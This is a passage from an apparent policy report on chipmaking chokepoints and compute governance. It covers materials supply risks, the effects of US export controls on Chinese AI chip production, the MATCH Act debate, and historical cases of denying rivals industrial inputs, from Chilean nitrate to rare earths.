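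This protection is shrinking as AI's share grows. If the forecast for TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2027 is right, losing more than 14 percent of output would reduce the supply of AI chips of that generation. A shock as large as the helium cut could then slow AI noticeably if stocks ran out. AI was a small customer in 2022, so what happened that year is a poor guide.

### The five questions for materials

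| Question | EUV photoresist | Helium | WF6 and its tungsten | Gallium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it? | Japan, apart from some plants abroad | United States (43% of output), Qatar (33%), Russia and Algeria | China for the tungsten and half of the gas; South Korea and Japan for much of the rest | China |
| Replacement time | 2 to 3 years for a first product from a skilled newcomer; longer for a full range | No good substitute, but recycling can replace most purchases | 18 to 24 months for gas plants; 2028 or later for some new tungsten | Probably a few years, if governments guarantee sales |
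| Buffer time | Less than a year, because it spoils | About 6 weeks to 4 months, longer with recycling | Probably a few months | Potentially years |
| Separability | Poor, but improving as AI takes more EUV wafers | Very poor; hospitals need it too | Very poor | Poor |
| Can the parties check? | Few plants, but very small volumes | Few large sources | Difficult, with many mines, traders and recyclers | Difficult, because small amounts are valuable |

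Photoresist is the only one of these materials that a state could not stockpile for a long breakout from an agreement. Gallium keeps for decades, but EUV resist becomes unreliable after a year. That would limit what a government could gain by preparing in secret, unless it also built its own resist plant.

Photoresist shipments are small, however, which makes them hard to find. In round figures, a very large fab that processes 100,000 wafers a month, with 20 EUV layers on each wafer and two millilitres of resist a layer, uses 4,000 litres a month. One lorry could carry that. Inspectors would do better to watch the few plants that make the resist than to search for it at borders.

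If other countries broke an agreement, China could withhold tungsten and fluorspar as well as gallium. It controls most of the world's tungsten and about 70 percent of its fluorspar, the raw material for hydrogen fluoride and many other chipmaking gases. China still has to import helium, though Jackson expects it to overcome this weakness in time. Each side could therefore disrupt the other's fabs for some months, which might help hold an agreement together in its early years.

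## What export controls on China have shown since 2019

Export controls on China are the only large test of chip chokepoints in practice, and so far they have restricted China's chips far more than its AI. They have held China's output of AI computing power to about 5 percent of Nvidia's, but the best Chinese model that anyone can download is only about three months behind the best American models on the market.

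In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire says the chip rules are meant to preserve the American lead by making it hard for China to train or run AI models at scale.

- 2019: Under American pressure, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine that SMIC had ordered.
- October 2022: The United States banned exports to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design, or better. It also stopped foreign fabs such as TSMC from making such chips for Chinese designers, and restricted sales of American tools to China's advanced fabs.
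- July to September 2023: Japan and then the Netherlands began to require licences for advanced chipmaking tools, including ASML's newer immersion scanners. The Dutch added two older models a year later.
- October 2023: Washington redrew its chip limits to catch the versions that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the first ones.
- December 2024: The United States restricted sales of HBM to China.
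- 2025: Washington halted sales of the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, in April and let them resume that summer. In December it announced that it would approve the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.
- November 2026: The United States began to require licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

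Most of the later rules closed gaps in earlier ones. The H200 decision loosened the controls, but few of those chips seem likely to reach China now. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 there under licence, though it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter. Beijing had already blocked imports of the H20, a move McGuire interprets as a negotiating tactic.

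### How much computing power China makes

Epoch AI bases its estimate of Chinese AI chip output on Huawei, which accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power that Chinese designers produce. It adds up the memory Huawei could have used from every source and calculates how many of Huawei's Ascend chips that memory would support. It then converts the chips into *H100 equivalents* by dividing each chip's arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100.

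By this method Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, compared with Nvidia's 4.5 million AI chips. In 2026 it will make 1.5 million, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. The difference in computing power is much larger. Huawei's 2026 chips equal 880,000 H100s, a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Adding the other Chinese designers brings China's total to about 1.1 million, or 5 percent of Nvidia's.

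Outsiders have had trouble counting the chips. For 2025, the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire used 800,000 as a deliberately extreme assumption, and it is now Epoch AI's central estimate. Some of the difference may come from whether forecasters count chips that Huawei assembled from foreign parts. The error did little to weaken McGuire's argument, because even the extreme case gave Huawei only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026. But inspectors checking an agreed limit would need much more accurate figures.

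The 2026 breakdown shows how much of Huawei's output still depends on foreign memory. The last column applies Epoch AI's conversion to each chip.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT; no HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
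| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Foreign HBM accounts for 43 percent of the total, and Huawei cannot legally buy any more. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM alone.

A teardown of Huawei's 910C, its leading chip of 2025, found logic dies made by TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. The chip was therefore largely a product of the foreign supply chain that the controls were meant to close off, although many people took it as proof that the controls had failed. McGuire suspects that TSMC made the vast majority of the dies in Huawei's 910 series, and perhaps all of them.

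### Which input holds production back

SMIC can make logic dies for AI chips, but slowly and with heavy losses. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three for similar work at TSMC.

SMIC's yields are secret, but Huawei's designs give a hint of them. The 910C had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the newer 950 has two of about 400. McGuire noticed that the 950 would be the weaker chip and read this as a sign that SMIC was struggling. Epoch AI offers a more specific explanation, which is that small dies waste less silicon. If defects fall at random with density $D$, the share of dies of area $A$ that escape them all is

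$$Y = e^{-DA}.$$

Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of the dies for a Huawei phone chip, each 137 square millimetres, work. That implies a density of 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At the same density, 18 percent of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies, so the smaller design would yield about twice as much working silicon from each wafer. A different assumed yield for the phone chip would change these figures but would still favour the smaller design.

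Despite these losses, memory has been the tighter limit for Huawei. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that Ascend production would need at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month. It expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, but Epoch AI thinks the remaining HBM is enough for only 430,000. Huawei designed the 950PR to work without HBM, at less than half the bandwidth of its sister chip, and reserves it for the part of AI work that reads memory least.

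Smaller designers may run out of wafers first. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that competition for SMIC's best production lines could keep Cambricon from tripling its output as planned. By 2028, weak logic will probably limit Huawei almost as much as the shortage of HBM. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, counting only Chinese HBM on Huawei's side, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia a total advantage in computing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028.

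Controls on logic and lithography came first and made Chinese chips worse and more expensive. The rule on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came more than two years later and now limits how many chips Huawei can make.

### What the stockpiles supplied

The HBM rule took a long time to have that effect because Chinese companies had months of warning. Epoch AI estimates that they bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte HBM stacks in the last few months of 2024.

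It estimates that Huawei got 80 percent of the stock, about 166 million gigabytes. On this estimate, Huawei had used about 122 million gigabytes by the end of 2025. That made some 300,000 chips with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 with 128, after a fifth of the memory was lost to failed packages. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would make another 280,000 chips in 2026. A few months of buying therefore supplied memory for nearly 1.2 million chips and delayed the full effect of the rule by one to two years. The shares and losses are assumptions, but the total fits Epoch AI's broader range of one to two million chips.

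Huawei stockpiled logic dies in a similar way. It obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through an intermediary that hid the real buyer, in breach of the American rules. SemiAnalysis counted more than 2.9 million dies, according to The Decoder, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs at two dies per chip, before losses. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, so the dies could have covered most of both years. It expected the stockpile to run out by about the middle of 2026.

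Half a billion dollars is very little to pay for two years of a country's leading AI chip, and is less than 3 percent of the value of Nvidia's inventory at the start of 2026.

Chinese fabs also rushed to buy machines. China accounted for 14 percent of ASML's machine sales in 2022. Its share rose to 46 percent in the third quarter of 2023, as the Dutch licensing rule took effect, and 49 percent in the first half of 2024, according to the company's quarterly results. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Stockpiled scanners are worth far more than stockpiled memory because fabs don't use them up.

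Governments negotiating a slowdown would face a worse version of this problem. The US government can write export rules in private, but its plans still leaked. Talks among several countries would take longer and be much more public.

### Smuggled memory and rented chips

Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but nobody has a good count of what is smuggled. Epoch AI's rough estimate for smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which it calls highly speculative, is enough for about 150,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and 80,000 in 2026. It based the estimate on unexplained jumps in the revenue of certain distributors. That amount would be useful to Huawei but small compared with the legal stockpile.

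Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers could provide, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's. That is reassuring for a policy of denying China AI chips but less so for slowing AI, because Huawei would still be making 11 million H100 equivalents a year, nearly half of what Nvidia is making in 2026.

Renting chips abroad has probably mattered more to Chinese AI companies than smuggling them. Until November 2026, American rules stopped these companies from buying the best Nvidia chips but let them use the same chips in foreign data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all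 its foreign computing power. If the time a release takes is inversely proportional to the computing power available, Moonshot must get about half of its computing power from abroad. This estimate is crude and relies on a second-hand remark by a company with a reason to complain, but better figures are hard to find.

### How far behind the models are

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared the benchmark scores of open models, whose weights anyone can download, with those of closed models, which companies sell access to. On 3 December the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, about three months behind the best closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

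This is a surprisingly small gap for a country that makes 5 percent as much computing power as one American company. McGuire gives a growth rate that helps to show how small it is. The computing power used to train the leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If computing power alone decided how good a model was, a developer with $G$ times less of it would be behind by

$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln G}{\ln 4.2}.$$

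Huawei produces about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, which would give a lag of 2.2 years. By the same calculation, a three-month lag corresponds to having only 1.4 times less computing power.

Several things could account for the difference. Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese developers use many Nvidia chips that they bought legally before each new rule took effect, and they rent others. They can also save computing power by following methods that others have already proved, and by *distillation*, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. American laboratories have unreleased models stronger than those they sell, so the true gap is wider than three months. Benchmark scores are also an imperfect guide to what a model can do in practice.

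Chinese developers say the shortage affects them. DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese laboratories, has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint. Its researchers found that a 910C delivers about 60 percent of the performance of an H100. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, it could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia chips. Chinese developers have not yet had to rely on Chinese hardware alone, so the three-month gap is weak evidence of how good their models would be if they did. The rule on overseas data centres may push them closer to that situation, and any effect would appear in the models of 2027.

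### The dispute over the MATCH Act

The debate over the next set of controls is about machines already in China. American toolmakers cannot sell to or service China's advanced fabs, but Dutch and Japanese companies still can in many cases. The MATCH Act, which has bipartisan support, would give allied governments 150 days to adopt the American restrictions. After that, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains, Washington would impose the rules itself on any tool that relies on American technology. In principle, it could fine companies that disobeyed, cut them off from that technology and even seize their assets.

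The bill's central provision bans selling immersion scanners to anyone in China, whether for advanced chips or old ones. Its versions have differed on servicing. According to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, the original House bill restricted servicing at all fabs run by five Chinese companies, including SMIC, Huawei and CXMT. The Senate's version, which went into the annual defence bill, would have cut off servicing for immersion scanners. Faisal reports that negotiators have since softened it, replacing the cut-off with a requirement that ASML get American permission to service restricted machines.

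Supporters think China is using the gap between American and allied rules to build advanced chips with Western machines, and that it will soon have its own machines, after which no control will work. According to the Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), China has imported hundreds of immersion scanners that need constant servicing from the Dutch company that made them. If that is right, cutting off service could reduce the output of fabs that a sales ban no longer affects because they already have the scanners.

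In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a lithography engineer with 30 years in the field, argues that forcing ASML to stop servicing its scanners in China would backfire. The engineer estimates that China has 350 immersion scanners in operation, worth more than $25 billion, which ASML's engineers now maintain. If ASML had to stop, Chinese toolmakers could take over the servicing and study the machines part by part. The engineer thinks the scanners' data would be even more valuable to them. The scanners constantly record their own performance, and ASML uses these records, which the fabs cannot see, to improve its designs. A Chinese toolmaker that could read them would learn how ASML develops scanners as well as how it builds them.

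The engineer also disputes that time is short, arguing that Nikon makes immersion scanners as good as ASML's but can't get them into advanced fabs, because a fab that has built its process around one supplier's machines has no reason to change. By this reasoning, continued sales by ASML would keep Chinese newcomers out of the market indefinitely.

The second argument looks weaker than the first. Beijing's rule on buying domestic equipment will get Chinese scanners into fabs whether or not ASML is selling. Chinese engineers have also already learned some of ASML's secrets by taking apart its older equipment. But a fab has a strong reason not to dismantle a scanner that is earning money, and a service ban would weaken that reason. The data would be useful only if Chinese engineers could read records that ASML hides even from its customers. Because the engineer is anonymous, readers also can't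 check whether he or she has a commercial interest in the outcome.

Cutting off service now has another drawback that neither side discusses. If Washington does so, China will train its own service engineers, and a later cutoff will be a weaker penalty for breaking an agreed slowdown.

The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill. It considers the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

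Congress had not passed the MATCH Act by 8 December 2026. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had agreed to attach it to the defence bill along with two other bills, one of which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed. But Senator Ruben Gallego has since said that the act is too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister was due in Washington the week of 8 December to argue against it.

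### Did the controls buy time or speed up replacement?

The argument that export controls delayed China rests mainly on how far its chips trail Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip of 2026 has half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's chip, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17-fold in 2027. SMIC's best process in volume production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI and McGuire both attribute this to the lithography controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind through 2030.

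McGuire estimates that if Nvidia had sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, they would have provided more computing power than China could produce itself in a year. China's annual production would not reach that level until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. On that basis, the ban on chip sales has delayed China by two or three years, provided that the chips stay out of the country.

The opposing case is that the controls created demand for Chinese chips and tools. Before them, a Chinese AI company had little reason to buy Huawei's Ascend chips, and a Chinese fab had little reason to try domestic tools. Now they often have no choice. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, while Huang says that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has dropped to zero. Huawei's revenue pays for its next generation of chips. The company has also set up a toolmaking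 company and is building fabs whose output could exceed that of comparable lines at SMIC. Chinese laboratories that have to use Ascends also find the faults in Huawei's software, which is how Nvidia's software became so good.

The controls have also pushed Chinese engineers towards chipmaking steps that export controls don't cover. Huawei cannot print smaller transistors, so it is learning to stack one layer of logic on another. Most of the machines for joining the layers are free of export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker of one such machine, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Huawei's first phone chip with stacked logic, made in 2026, has 54 percent more transistors for its area than its predecessor. AI chips are much larger and hotter, and Huawei doesn't plan to stack their logic until 2030.

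It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused. SMEE and CXMT both predate them, and the state would have kept funding the industry anyway. The controls added customers, which a new supplier probably needs more than subsidies.

The evidence so far suggests that the controls have delayed China, at least in chip production. The argument that they speed up China's replacement of foreign technology is mostly about the 2030s. In a scenario that is optimistic for China, Epoch AI projects that the country's HBM capacity would grow 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, enough for Huawei to make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. Nvidia should be producing far more than that by then, and supporters of denial would count that gap as a success.

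### From denying one country to limiting all of them

The same 12 to 18 million would be a serious problem for a coordinated slowdown. It equals half to four-fifths of Nvidia's 2026 production. If other countries had stopped making AI chips and China broke the agreement in 2030 with that capacity in place, China could restore much of today's supply by itself. Each year of export controls probably makes this worse, because China is building an industry that an agreement would later have to cover.

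The controls have never tested whether chokepoints can be used to reduce the world's supply of AI chips, and Nvidia's output of these chips rose by almost a third between 2025 and 2026.

In other respects, a shared limit might work better than denying chips to China has. Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier partly by renting American chips and learning from American models. If every country accepted the limit, developers could not rent chips from an unrestricted country or learn from its more advanced models. The same proportional cut in chips could therefore slow AI by more than the three-month gap suggests.

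Stockpiling would also be harder for everyone at once than it was for China alone. The 208 million gigabytes of HBM that Chinese companies bought in 2024 would be less than 5 percent of world demand in 2026, an amount one buyer can take from the market without much trouble. If all the large buyers tried to store a year's supply before an agreement took effect, they would compete for the output of fabs that are already full, and most would fail.

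## Past attempts to deny rivals an industrial input

The controls on China are only seven years old, too recent to show how a long denial campaign ends. Four older campaigns suggest that a state can replace a vital input within a year or two if its engineers already know another way to make it, but may never catch up if it has to learn the process while its rivals keep improving it. China already makes a little HBM, so its position there is roughly that of Germany with nitrate in 1914, while its position in EUV looks more like the Soviet Union's in chips.

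### Chilean nitrate in the First World War

Armies needed nitric acid to make explosives, and nitric acid was made from nitrate. Chile mined nearly all of the world's natural nitrate. In 1903 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald warned that a country able to close Chile's few harbours would leave its opponent almost unable to fight.

Germany was the largest customer for Chilean nitrate, which supplied 52 percent of the 222,500 tons of nitrogen the country used in 1913, according to *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015). Most of the rest was ammonia from gasworks and coke ovens. A new process at the chemical company BASF supplied less than 2 percent.

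On 8 December 1914 a British fleet destroyed a German squadron off the Falkland Islands, after which the Royal Navy controlled the route from Chile. Germany took 33 percent of Chile's nitrate exports in 1913 and none in 1915, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*.

BASF's process made ammonia from air and hydrogen:

$$\text{N}_2 + 3\,\text{H}_2 \rightarrow 2\,\text{NH}_3.$$

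Nitrogen and hydrogen shrink from four volumes of gas to two when they form ammonia, so high pressure favours the reaction. The reaction gives off heat, so low temperature favours it too, but also makes it far too slow. In 1909 Fritz Haber got around this in the laboratory by using a catalyst and a pressure of about 200 atmospheres, drawing off the small amount of ammonia that formed, and recirculating the remaining gas. Carl Bosch of BASF needed four more years to build a factory. Hydrogen seeped into the steel of his converters and made them burst, until he lined them with soft iron and drilled holes in the outer wall to let the gas escape. Production began in September 1913, eleven months before the First World War.

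Making explosives also required converting ammonia to nitric acid, which BASF had not yet done on a large scale. In October 1914 Bosch promised the government that BASF would do so, and production began in May 1915. By the end of 1915 German industry was making 90 percent of the nitrogen its explosives needed, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Blockade (of Germany)* (2020).

| Source of Germany's nitrogen (short tons a year) | 1913 | 1918 |
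|---|---|---|
| Chilean nitrate | 128,000 | None |
| Ammonia from coal | 121,000 | At most 134,000 |
| Cyanamide process | 4,760 | 60,000 |
| Haber-Bosch process | 7,000 | 215,000 |

The first row is Travis's figure, converted, and the others come from Jones (1920), in *Nitrogen*. Some of the 1913 figures describe capacity rather than output. Haber-Bosch production grew 31-fold in five years. BASF's second plant, at Leuna, shipped its first ammonia eleven months after construction began.

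Travis shows that the older cyanamide process supplied much of Germany's ammonia in the early years, although popular accounts give Haber and Bosch nearly all the credit. The process heats calcium carbide in nitrogen, then uses steam to turn the product into ammonia. It takes a great deal of electricity, but German firms had already perfected it. Even in 1918, Hoechst, which relied largely on cyanamide, made 375 tons of nitric acid a day, while BASF made 140.

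How close Germany came to running out of nitrate depends on how much its army captured at Antwerp, and the sources differ widely. Travis puts the amount at more than 20,000 tons, Jones at 400,000. Explosives makers needed about 20,000 tons in November 1914 alone, so Travis's figure amounts to about one month's supply, while Jones's would have lasted twenty months and given the new factories until the summer of 1916. Travis's figure is probably safer because it could draw on a century of later research, and it implies that Germany had very little time to spare.

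Historians also disagree about the wider blockade. In *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1*, Broadberry and Vonyó (2025) attribute at most a quarter of the fall in German food consumption to the blockade. They blame most of the fall on Germany's own mobilisation, which wrecked domestic production.

The United States tried to copy the Haber process during the war and did badly. In October 1917 the government began building a plant in Alabama from designs that a company had tested only on a small scale. At the Armistice, thirteen months later, the plant still did not run properly. A much larger cyanamide plant nearby, built by engineers who had run one before, was in good order. Jones thought the Haber plant could be fixed for a small fraction of its original cost, so the Americans mostly lacked practice.

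Chile's government drew about half its revenue from a tax on nitrate exports. The country did well during the war because Allied buyers took up Germany's share, but it suffered afterwards, when synthetic nitrogen displaced natural nitrate. ASML and SK Hynix have reason to fear that substitutes will displace their products too, and in a coordinated slowdown no other buyers would make up for their lost sales in the meantime.

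### German ball bearings, 1943–1944

Ball bearings let shafts turn with little friction, and every kind of military vehicle and machine contained them. About half of Germany's capacity to make them was in one town, Schweinfurt. American planners reasoned that destroying the factories there would halt war production. The US Army Air Forces bombed them between August and October 1943 and suffered heavy losses, including 60 bombers in the main October raid alone. It did not return until February 1944.

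After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry, found no measurable damage to German arms production from the attacks. *Economic Warfare* (Harrison 2023) presents the episode as a standard example of how well modern economies withstand attack. Manufacturers ran down their stocks and fitted plain bearings, which have no balls, wherever these would do. The government moved workers and machines to sites that were harder to hit. Neutral Sweden kept selling Germany bearings until late in the war.

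The economist Mancur Olson drew a general lesson from this in 1962, as a VoxEU commentary explains. The planners had assumed that each tank or aircraft needed a fixed number of ball bearings, so that losing half the bearings meant losing half the weapons. Olson pointed out that many of the bearings went to uses that did not matter. If essential uses take a share $e$ of normal supply, and an attack removes a fraction $L$ of it, the defender can still meet

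$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{1-L}{e}\right)$$

of its essential needs. With $e$ at 40 percent, a loss of half changes nothing, while a loss of 90 percent leaves only a quarter of the essential needs covered.

AI companies could respond in the same way. A company that needed 40 percent of its new chips to develop models could lose half its supply and absorb the whole loss by using fewer chips to serve customers. But it would lose revenue, which would eventually hurt its research.

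Not everyone accepted the survey's verdict. Carl Spaatz, who had commanded the American strategic bombers, supposedly refused to read the report, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* (2008). A more serious objection comes from Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who wrote in his memoirs that continued attacks on the bearing plants would have halted arms production within about four months. Speer had reasons to exaggerate the importance of his own rescue work, but the pause from October to February did give him the time he said he needed. The survey's finding is also open to question because German arms output was rising in 1943 and might have risen faster without the raids.

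The attack on synthetic fuel was more successful. Germany made nearly all its aviation fuel from coal in a few specialised plants, which were themselves a substitute for imported oil. The Allies began bombing the plants in May 1944, and in August Germany lost access to the Romanian oilfields. Germany's last major offensive in the west, that December, depended on capturing Allied fuel. Olson used the case to show the limits of substitution. The American survey concluded that the bombers should have hit the plants earlier and more often, while the British survey gave more credit to the bombing of the railways, which kept the remaining fuel from being delivered.

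### CoCom and Soviet chips

In January 1950 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, to agree on what they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. By 1982 it had fifteen members, including Japan. It was not based on a treaty, and any member could block an exception to the agreed lists. Computers, chips and the machines for making them were among the goods it controlled most tightly, because modern weapons depended on them and only the members made good ones.

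The Soviet Union responded by stealing and copying. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) judged that Moscow got the overwhelming share of its militarily significant Western technology through spies and illegal trade. American intelligence counted more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment that the Soviet Union acquired between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. Soviet engineers also copied Western processors and whole computer families.

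None of this closed the Soviet gap in microelectronics. The Soviet Union built a closed city for the industry, Zelenograd, and spent lavishly on it, but fell rapidly behind and was at least seven years back by the mid-1980s, according to Asia Times. *The Farewell Dossier* (2008), an account of a Cold War intelligence operation, puts the lag in computers and microelectronics at more than a decade. If the number of transistors on the best chips doubles every two years, a seven-year lag means chips with about an eleventh as many transistors ($2^{3.5} \approx 11$), and a ten-year lag means a thirty-second. If the lag stays constant, so does the ratio, but the absolute difference grows with every generation. Anyone who copies a finished chip also starts each generation several years late.

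It is hard to say how much of the lag CoCom caused. American intelligence put much of the blame on the Soviet system. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* describes officials who restricted access to computers for fear of losing control of information, ministries that quarrelled, and customers who waited for repairs and had no way to tell designers what was wrong. The CIA thought similar causes lay behind the lag in microelectronics. Given these problems, the Soviet Union would probably have fallen behind even with free access to Western machines, although it would have had better computers.

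The Toshiba-Kongsberg case shows how exporters evaded the controls. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, delivered four large milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. The machines could cut ship propellers smooth enough to run quietly. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model that needed no CoCom approval. An employee of the trading firm that arranged the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985, and the case became public in 1987. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years.

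American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to detect. Critics replied that the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived, and that a spy ring in the US Navy had told Moscow how easily the Americans could hear them. The sale was worth under $20 million to Toshiba Machine, and CoCom learned of it only because an insider talked. An agreement on chips would face the same risk that any supplier could secretly make a banned sale.

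Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992), the standard political history of CoCom, treats American leadership as central. The allies cooperated best when the control lists stuck to goods of clear military value and when Washington kept to its own rules. In the 1970s the United States requested more exceptions than any other member, which made it awkward to press the others to comply. In 1982 it tried to stop European companies from using American technology to equip a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and Washington backed down within months. The dispute over the MATCH Act is much like the pipeline dispute.

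### Rare earths and Japan, 2010

In 2010 China produced about 97 percent of the world's rare earths, which are used in magnets for motors, hard drives and weapons. Japan was its most exposed customer. The political scientist Eugene Gholz treated this as a “most-dangerous case” of dependence but judged the danger far lower than many feared, according to the Strauss Center's *In CFR Report, Gholz Examines Case of China, Rare Earth Elements* (2014).

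In September 2010, Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler near islands that both countries claim. Within weeks, Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan largely stopped, and did not return to normal for about two months. Beijing denied ordering a ban. It had already cut its export quotas for all countries by about 40 percent that summer, so researchers still disagree about what the ban itself did. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* uses a statistical model to separate the ban's effects from those of the quotas and China's pricing policy.

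Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, chose to study China's restrictions on rare earth exports to Japan because the conditions looked like the best possible for a sanction, and found that Japan escaped most of the harm. They argue that a supplier's market share is a poor guide to the damage it can do, which depends on how easily everyone else in the market can adjust. Japanese firms had stockpiles, smugglers moved rare earths out of China, and some exporters sold them as simple alloys that the quotas did not cover. Oil refiners switched catalysts and magnet makers used less rare earth in each magnet, according to the Cato Institute's *Global Industry Will Outmaneuver China's Rare Earth Export Controls*. New mines in Australia and a reopened one in California reduced China's share of production to about 70 percent by 2014.

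The Cato Institute, which argues for free markets, ends its account here. Prices collapsed after 2011, and the owner of the Californian mine went bankrupt in 2015. The next owner sent the mine's ore concentrate to China for processing, because hardly anyone else could separate the metals cheaply. China still had about 90 percent of world processing, according to the figures behind Akimitsu's concentration index. When China suspended exports of several rare earths and magnets in April 2025, some carmakers had to stop production lines within weeks.

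Fifteen years of warning had produced new mines but not enough processing plants. Markets adjusted quickly to the shortage and reverted when it ended. This slightly favors a coordinated slowdown, because private firms won't maintain a costly substitute that nobody needs. But a government that expected the slowdown agreement to fail might pay for one anyway.

### What decided the results

| Case | Did the target know another method? | Did the input keep changing? | Who could still supply the target? | What happened |
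|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrate | Yes, and it had working plants | No, only the quantity grew | Norway, in small amounts | Replaced for explosives in about a year |
| Ball bearings | Yes, for many uses | Hardly | Other German plants and Sweden | No measured effect on arms output |
| Soviet chips | Partly, by copying | Yes, very fast | Spies, smugglers and careless members | A lag of at least seven years |
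| Rare earths | Yes, for mining | No | Smugglers, then new mines | Short disruption, but lasting dependence in processing |

An alternative that the target had already used in practice seems to have mattered most. Germany could expand Haber-Bosch so fast because BASF's engineers knew every detail of the process. The Americans knew the chemistry, but after thirteen months and plenty of money they still did not have a plant that ran well.

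China's position in HBM is closer to BASF's than to the Americans'. CXMT has a production line, but most of its output is unusable. Wang and colleagues' forecast implies that its HBM capacity will grow 20-fold in about three years. That looks ambitious, given that Haber-Bosch output took five years to grow 31-fold even with a war driving it. BASF could also build more copies of a converter that already worked, whereas CXMT still has to raise its yield. Graphics memory can replace HBM for some uses, just as plain bearings replaced some ball bearings.

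EUV more closely resembles the cases of the American Haber plant and Soviet chips. Chinese engineers know which approach works, but ASML and its suppliers have the practical knowledge. If China eventually gets a scanner to print wafers, it will then face years of trouble like Bosch had with his converters. Meanwhile, China already has immersion lithography, which is an inferior substitute, as plain bearings were.

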